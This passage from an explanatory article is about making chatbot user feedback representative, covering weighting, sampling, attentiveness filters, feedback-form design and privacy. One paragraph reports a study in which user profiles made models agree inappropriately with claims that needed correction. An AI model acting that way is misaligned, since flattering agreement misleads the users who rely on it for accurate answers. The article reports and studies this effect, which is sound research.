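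The researchers compared training with user profiles to the same kind of training without them. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The personalised model won 61% of the time on fit with the user's preferences and 51% overall, against 53% and 48% for the model trained without profiles. But the judge used a profile written with the same instructions as the training profiles, so part of the gain may reflect a closer match to an AI-written description of the user, which may differ from what the user wanted. In a separate test, ten people preferred the personalised model's answers to the untrained model's 74% of the time, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

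Personalisation helps regular users first, because the chatbot has more of their messages to learn from. Someone who has had only one or two conversations would mostly get the default style. If regular users no longer depend on the default, a company could reasonably choose it mainly to suit occasional users. The company would also have to keep more information about its regular users, which some may not want.

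A more serious objection is that personalisation may entrench what a regular user already likes, including things they would later tire of. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people rated warm chatbots less engaging over time and cold ones more engaging. A profile based on somebody's first week might keep the chatbot warm long after that stopped being a good choice. The person might never see a plainer style, and so never get to say they preferred it.

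Profiles can also make a chatbot less likely to disagree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages whose claims called for correction or caution. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different simulated person also increased it, so some of the effect seems to come from social context rather than from knowing the user's views. The profiles were synthetic and the researchers measured single replies from existing models, so the study doesn't show whether people's preferences become more fixed over months of personalised answers.

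Jin and colleagues' method can update a profile as new messages arrive, which would help people who say they want something different. It would do less for people who slowly lose interest and never complain.

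## Ways to gather more representative feedback

A company first has to decide whose opinions its feedback should represent, and it can't use a statistical method to make that choice. It can then make the feedback more representative by changing whom it asks, when it asks and how it combines the answers.

### Choosing the target population

In the invented chatbot, 40% of the ten regular users and 70% of the 90 occasional users like the new version, but each regular user has 20 times as many conversations. The version's approval depends on the target population:

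| Target population | Approval | What the figure tells the company |
|---|---|---|
| Present users, each counted once | 67% | How many customers like the version |
| Present conversations | 49% | How much of the chatbot's use comes from people who like it |
| Likely users in a year | 69%, if 200 more occasional users with the same tastes join | Whether the version suits the people it hopes to attract |
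| Everyone the answers affect | Unknown | Whether the version is good for people who don't use it |

The third figure is a forecast. Newcomers may have different tastes from today's occasional users, and some newcomers will become regulars. The fourth group includes people who never see a thumbs button, such as the recipient of an email the chatbot wrote. The company would have to recruit these people separately to learn what they think.

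The people a company should consider can depend on the decision it is making. Counting each user once seems reasonable when the company sets the default length of answers, because everyone gets the default. When it decides how the chatbot should handle medical questions, it also needs to consider patients whose relatives ask on their behalf.

### Whether regular users should count for more

One argument for giving extra weight to regular users' feedback is that they have more at stake. Someone who uses a chatbot every working day will run into an annoying change about 20 times a month. But frequency is only a rough guide to stakes. A person who asks one question a month about their medication may lose more from a bad answer than a programmer loses from 20 wordy ones.

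Regular users may also be better informed, because they have had more chances to see where the chatbot fails. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, made a related argument in a 1986 paper about "lead users", people who have a need months or years before most of the market and would benefit greatly from a solution. A programmer who already leaves a chatbot working on one project for hours may be a lead user, but somebody who asks for a recipe every evening probably isn't. Von Hippel wanted companies to learn from lead users' needs and ideas and then check whether the resulting products suited ordinary customers, which doesn't require giving lead users extra votes.

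The main argument against giving regular users' feedback extra weight is that they may dislike a new version mostly because they are attached to the current one, and the dislike may fade within weeks. Von Hippel himself warned that familiarity with existing products makes it hard for people to imagine different ones. Relearning a routine does take effort, but because that effort is temporary, it is a better reason to keep the old format available for a few months than to abandon the new one.

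Regular users may also differ from future users. However, some newcomers will become regulars, and judging by the Copilot logs, they seem to stand out almost from the start. A company could therefore pay particular attention to newcomers who return often in their first few weeks. They probably share many of the regulars' needs but have had little time to grow attached to the old version.

Sometimes the company doesn't need to settle this argument. Approval of the invented version would be 65% if each regular user counted twice and 59% if each counted five times. It would fall to 50% only if each regular user counted as much as 18 occasional users, so a company that needs a simple majority would make the same decision under any smaller weight.

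### Choosing whom to ask

The simplest way to stop a few people from dominating the results is to limit how many ratings each person can contribute. Suppose everyone rates every conversation. With a limit of five ratings a month, the regular users supply 50 and the occasional users 90, so measured approval is 59%. With a limit of one, it is 67%. The company can also get 67% by averaging each person's ratings and then averaging across people, which uses all the data. If it sets a limit, it should keep a random selection of each person's ratings, because keeping the earliest would favour first impressions. Neither approach helps if occasional users rarely rate anything.

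A company can sample users by activity and tenure to hear from enough people of each kind. It might collect 100 answers from each of four groups: regular newcomers, occasional newcomers, regular long-standing users and occasional long-standing users. Each group's approval rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues did something similar with age, ethnicity and politics, collecting between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of their 22 groups.

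The company should sort people by their activity before the test. If a new version makes some regular users visit less often, sorting them by their later activity would move the least satisfied ones into the occasional group and make both groups' results misleading. People who join during the test have no earlier activity, so they need a group of their own.

Within each group, the people who volunteer an opinion may still differ from those who don't. A company can reduce this problem by choosing users at random and asking them directly. It should choose from everyone who has used the product in, say, the last 90 days, because a sample of today's visitors would contain too many regular users.

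Many people will ignore the request, as they did in LinkedIn's mobile survey. The company can then follow up more persistently with a random sample of them. Suppose it asks 1,000 people and 200 answer, of whom 50% approve of the new version. It picks 100 of the other 800 at random and offers them a small payment. Eighty of these people answer, and 70% of them approve. If they are typical of the 800, overall approval is

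0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66%

The 20 people who still didn't answer may have different views, and the payment may have made some answers more favourable. But the company has learned that its first respondents were probably more critical than its other users.

Opt-in test groups mostly attract enthusiasts, who tend to tolerate unfinished features and write detailed reports. Their feedback is useful for finding faults but is a poor guide to how popular a version will be. Randomly assigning versions within the group gives a fair comparison among enthusiasts, but the result may not apply to other users. A company could get a broader group by inviting randomly chosen users, and it should record how many regular and occasional users decline.

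### Reweighting the ratings

A company that already has a lopsided set of ratings can use post-stratification, which makes each group count according to its share of the target population. Suppose it has 290 ratings of the new version, 200 from regular users and 90 from occasional ones. Each rating gets the weight

weight = group's share of users / group's share of ratings

| | Regular users | Occasional users |
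|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 10% | 90% |
| Share of ratings | 200 / 290 = 69% | 90 / 290 = 31% |
| Weight of each rating | 0.145 | 2.9 |
| Positive ratings | 80 | 63 |
| Positive ratings after weighting | 11.6 | 182.7 |

The weighted positive ratings add up to 194.3. Dividing by 290 gives a user-weighted average of 67%, compared with 49% in the raw data.

The result is less precise than 290 ratings might suggest, because it depends mostly on the 90 from occasional users. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many equally weighted ratings would be about as precise. If w is the weight of each rating, then

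effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 290² / (200 × 0.145² + 90 × 2.9²) ≈ 110

The margin of error is therefore about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 for 290 equally weighted ratings.

This still treats every rating as a separate opinion. If the 200 regular ratings came from ten people who each gave the same verdict 20 times, the company has heard from only 100 people, and the effective sample is 100. The effective sample falls only slightly because the weights had already reduced each regular user's 20 ratings to a total of 2.9, the same as one rating from an occasional user. But an approval figure for regular users alone would reflect the opinions of only ten people, even though it was calculated from 200 ratings.

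Small groups can also receive extreme weights. If three of the 290 ratings came from a group that makes up 20% of users, each would have a weight of about 19, and one unusual person could noticeably change the average. The company could merge the group with a similar one or use partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates for small groups toward the overall average. Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling to adjust their rankings for demographic groups. A company could do the same with activity and tenure groups, but it might then underestimate how much a small group disagrees until it had more data.

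### What weights can't fix

Reweighting assumes that the people in a group who rate answers are similar to those who don't. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Cisco researchers Morandi and Viswanathan simulated a case where this is false. They took answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted 62% of them as satisfactory, and simulated users who were more likely to give a thumbs rating when they were dissatisfied. The raw ratings were 26% positive, and weighting them by topic raised this only to 38%.

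Weighting ratings by topic can't correct for differences in how often users rate good and bad conversations. Suppose 1,000 conversations about one topic receive 16 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down. If users rated 4% of both the good and the bad conversations, 400 went well. If they rated 2% of the good ones and 12% of the bad ones, 800 went well. Both cases produce the same ratings, so the company can't tell whether 40% or 80% of the conversations went well.

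Morandi and Viswanathan address this by assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. This raised their estimate to 55%, though the plausible range was 38% to 72%. The assumptions fit the simulation unusually well, since its satisfied users responded about 7% of the time on average and its dissatisfied users were typically about three times as likely to respond. When the researchers made both groups equally likely to rate, the method missed the true figure by 12.5 points, while the raw average missed it by only 2.5.

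The researchers believe that companies can find the necessary response rates in their own feedback data. But in the example of 1,000 conversations, there are 1.5 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up whether dissatisfied users are six times as likely as satisfied users to rate or no more likely. To tell these cases apart, a company needs opinions from people who didn't volunteer them, which it could get from a random survey with a good response rate.

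Weighting can't account for people missing from the data, because they gave no answers to weight. Suppose that, in addition to the 100 current users, 20 people tried the new version and soon left. If two of them liked it, approval among all 120 people is 58%. If 18 liked it, approval is 71%. The current users' ratings are the same in both cases, so no way of weighting them can show which is true.

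A language model may be an unreliable substitute for missing users when judging answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models resolved 9–32% more cases when they could use people's feedback, but language models acting as judges often preferred the answers written without it. The researchers speculate that the feedback contained information the models lacked. If so, a model judge could miss the problems that made people leave.

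### Following people over time

To learn why people left, a company could survey a random sample of users who haven't returned for 60 days, including those who lost interest without closing their accounts. Some won't reply, and others may misremember why they stopped. Asking people when they cancel would reach them while they still remember their reasons, but it would miss those who leave without cancelling.

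Following a fixed cohort shows how many opinions are missing. The company lists everyone who received the new version in a given week and keeps them all in its calculations. Suppose 1,000 people start, and 600 answer a survey 12 weeks later. If 420 of them approve, approval among respondents is 70%. Approval in the whole cohort could be from 42%, if none of the missing people approve, to 82%, if all of them do. The company could use the missing people's last known ratings to estimate where the true figure falls in this range, though their opinions may have changed since.

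Asking the same person repeatedly can influence their answers. To avoid this, the company could randomly split the cohort into three groups and survey one in week 1, one in week 4 and one in week 12. The results might still not apply to people who join later, when the product and its competitors have changed.

Delayed ratings can correct some mistakes in immediate ones, such as a thumbs-up for a spreadsheet formula that turned out to be wrong. Frik and colleagues recommend giving people five to ten seconds to withdraw feedback after sending it, and suggest testing an option to edit it. To let people correct their rating of a faulty formula, the edit option would need to stay available for days or weeks. But delayed ratings don't necessarily measure habituation, because a person can reconsider one answer a week later without having used the new version again. They also miss people who have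 forgotten the answer or don't come back.

To find out whether a new version stays popular, a company can keep a small random group on the old version for several months. Google's cookie-cookie-day design also separates the effect of long exposure from other changes. Maintaining the old version is expensive, and the company has to withhold improvements from some users, though it should still give everyone urgent safety fixes. If the company can't wait months, the jackknife correction can reduce heavy-user bias in a short test, but it can't show how people's opinions will change.

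### Filters for careless ratings

A larger and more balanced sample may still contain people who click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify them. The product shows people two answers at a time, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. Someone who reads carefully should usually choose the stronger model's answer, while someone who clicks at random should choose it half the time. More precisely:

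P(user chooses the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is the probability that an attentive person would choose the stronger model's answer. The person's attentiveness, η, runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.8, a person with an η of 0.2 chooses the stronger model's answer 56% of the time. An algorithm alternates between estimating each person's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until the estimates settle. The company then trains its model only on choices from people who seem attentive.

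Cai and Li use "casual users" to mean people who choose carelessly, however often they use the product. They tested the filter with 400 simulated users who made 30 to 50 choices each. In eight comparisons, keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 8 percentage points. However, the same reward model made the attentive users' choices and judged the results, so the experiments don't show whether real people would prefer the model trained on filtered data.

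The filter could also remove many newcomers. One of Cai and Li's rules keeps only people who are at least 95% likely to be attentive. Suppose 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest have 0.2, as in one of the simulations, and μ is 0.74. A newcomer who always chose the stronger model's answer would need six choices to pass. Attentive people sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, so most would need more choices, typically around 20. On Chatbot Arena, where the average visitor had voted fewer than three times, the rule would have excluded most people. Keeping the top 80% of users instead may be more lenient, but all the simulated users made at least 30 choices, so the experiments don't show how this would affect people who made only two.

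Unusual preferences can also look like carelessness. Cai and Li point out that a fully attentive person with a μ of 0.6 chooses the stronger model's answer 60% of the time, as does a person with a μ of 1 and an attentiveness of 0.2. If occasional users mostly ask simple questions that both models answer well, their choices will be split almost evenly even when they read both answers carefully.

Cai and Li suggest estimating μ separately for groups of people who ask about similar subjects. A company could do this for regular and occasional users and check how many people the filter removes from each group. It could also give doubtful choices less weight instead of discarding them. Post-stratification should come after filtering, because the filter may change the mix of users again. One drawback of the method is that users sometimes receive an answer from a model the company knows is worse.

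### Designing the feedback form

People can't give feedback if they don't notice the form or understand it. Frik and colleagues inspected 32 products with feedback tools, then asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to review some of the tools. Each person assessed three products on 11 criteria, such as whether the feedback button was easy to find. The researchers then built a prototype and tested it in interviews with 13 eBay buyers and sellers.

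Every participant noticed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons when they appeared below an AI-generated answer, but some missed them when they appeared on top of an image. Some products the researchers inspected showed a feedback button only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Others offered feedback on their website but not on phones. If occasional users are more likely to use a phone, the lack of a feedback option there would reduce their share of the ratings for a reason unrelated to their opinions.

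The main recommendations were:

- Put clearly visible thumbs below the answer, and say what they rate.
- Accept a thumbs rating without requiring an explanation.
- Offer six to eight preset reasons for both good and bad ratings, including "Other", and a box for comments.
- Provide a separate "Report a problem" link for people who think the thumbs are not meant for serious issues.
- Use the same form on phones and computers.
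- Explain who will see the feedback and how the company will use it.

The researchers also suggest collecting background information about people who give feedback, to help control for bias in the sample. To compare regular and occasional users, the most useful details would be how often they use the AI feature and when they first used it. All 13 participants had used eBay for at least a year, and seven for more than 15 years, but five used its AI features less than once a year. A company that adds AI to an older product should therefore measure tenure from when a person first used the AI feature rather than when they opened their account.

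A better form would probably attract more ratings, but the study doesn't show whether it would attract a more representative mix of people. The interviewers asked participants to report a problem, so the tests showed whether people could use the form, not whether they would bother to in everyday life. eBay funded the research, employs two of the researchers and reviewed the manuscript, but outside researchers ran the user tests.

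### Privacy and the tracking of users

Capping ratings and following cohorts both require a company to recognise when two ratings come from the same person. This is difficult on compar:IA, the French voting site, because visitors don't need accounts. Termignon and colleagues may introduce optional accounts, but the people who created them would probably be the site's keenest visitors, so their data would have the same problem as data from an opt-in test group.

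Protecting privacy can also affect which opinions remain in the public data. The site excludes about 5% of conversations and their votes because an automated check flags them as possibly containing personal information. This probably removes more conversations about health or family problems than about history homework.

Instead of identifying people, a company could sometimes attach broad labels to each rating, such as "active on 4–10 days last month" and "first used the chatbot over a year ago", and discard the account number. Those labels would be enough to report results by group and to do post-stratification. To cap the number of ratings per person or follow a cohort for 12 weeks, the company could give each person a random code and delete it after the study. Someone in a very small group might still be identifiable, so the company should merge such groups with others.

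Frik and colleagues also tried a switch that let people send feedback without their user ID. Most participants weren't very concerned about being identified, and a few doubted that the switch would work. The company should report anonymous ratings separately, because it can't assume that users who choose anonymity resemble everyone else.

### Reporting each group before the average

A company that looks at the groups separately can see that 40% of regular users and 70% of occasional users approve, rather than seeing only the 67% average. It should also report how many people had no preference, to distinguish a group that is evenly divided between two versions, and may need a choice of settings, from one that can't tell them apart and doesn't need that choice. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked which model was better overall,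 but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Ties also rose with age, from 9.7% among people aged 18–34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 or over.

The more groups a company compares, the more likely it is to find a difference that is due only to chance. If it makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences exist, it will get one false alarm on average. So it should choose the most important groups in advance and check any surprising result with new data.

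A product team testing a new version of a chatbot could proceed as follows:

1. Before the test, write down the target population and the result that would justify a release. For example, the team might require approval from 55% of current users and at least 45% of regular users.
2. Group existing users by how often they used the chatbot in the previous month and how long ago they first used it. Put people who join during the test in a separate group.
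3. Assign the old and new versions at random within each group. Keep everyone in the count, including people who leave.
4. Survey randomly chosen people in weeks 1, 4 and 12, asking each person only once. Aim for about 100 answers per group and version in each of these weeks.
5. Follow up with a random sample of people who didn't answer, and survey some of those who stopped using the chatbot.
6. Report each group's approval, response rate and number of departures. Then calculate the weighted average and its effective sample size, and check whether another reasonable target population would change the decision.
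7. Use thumbs ratings, written complaints and opt-in testers to look for faults. Investigate any serious fault that the team can reproduce, even if only a few people report it.
8. If the release can't wait until week 12, keep a small random group on the old version and set a date to review the decision.
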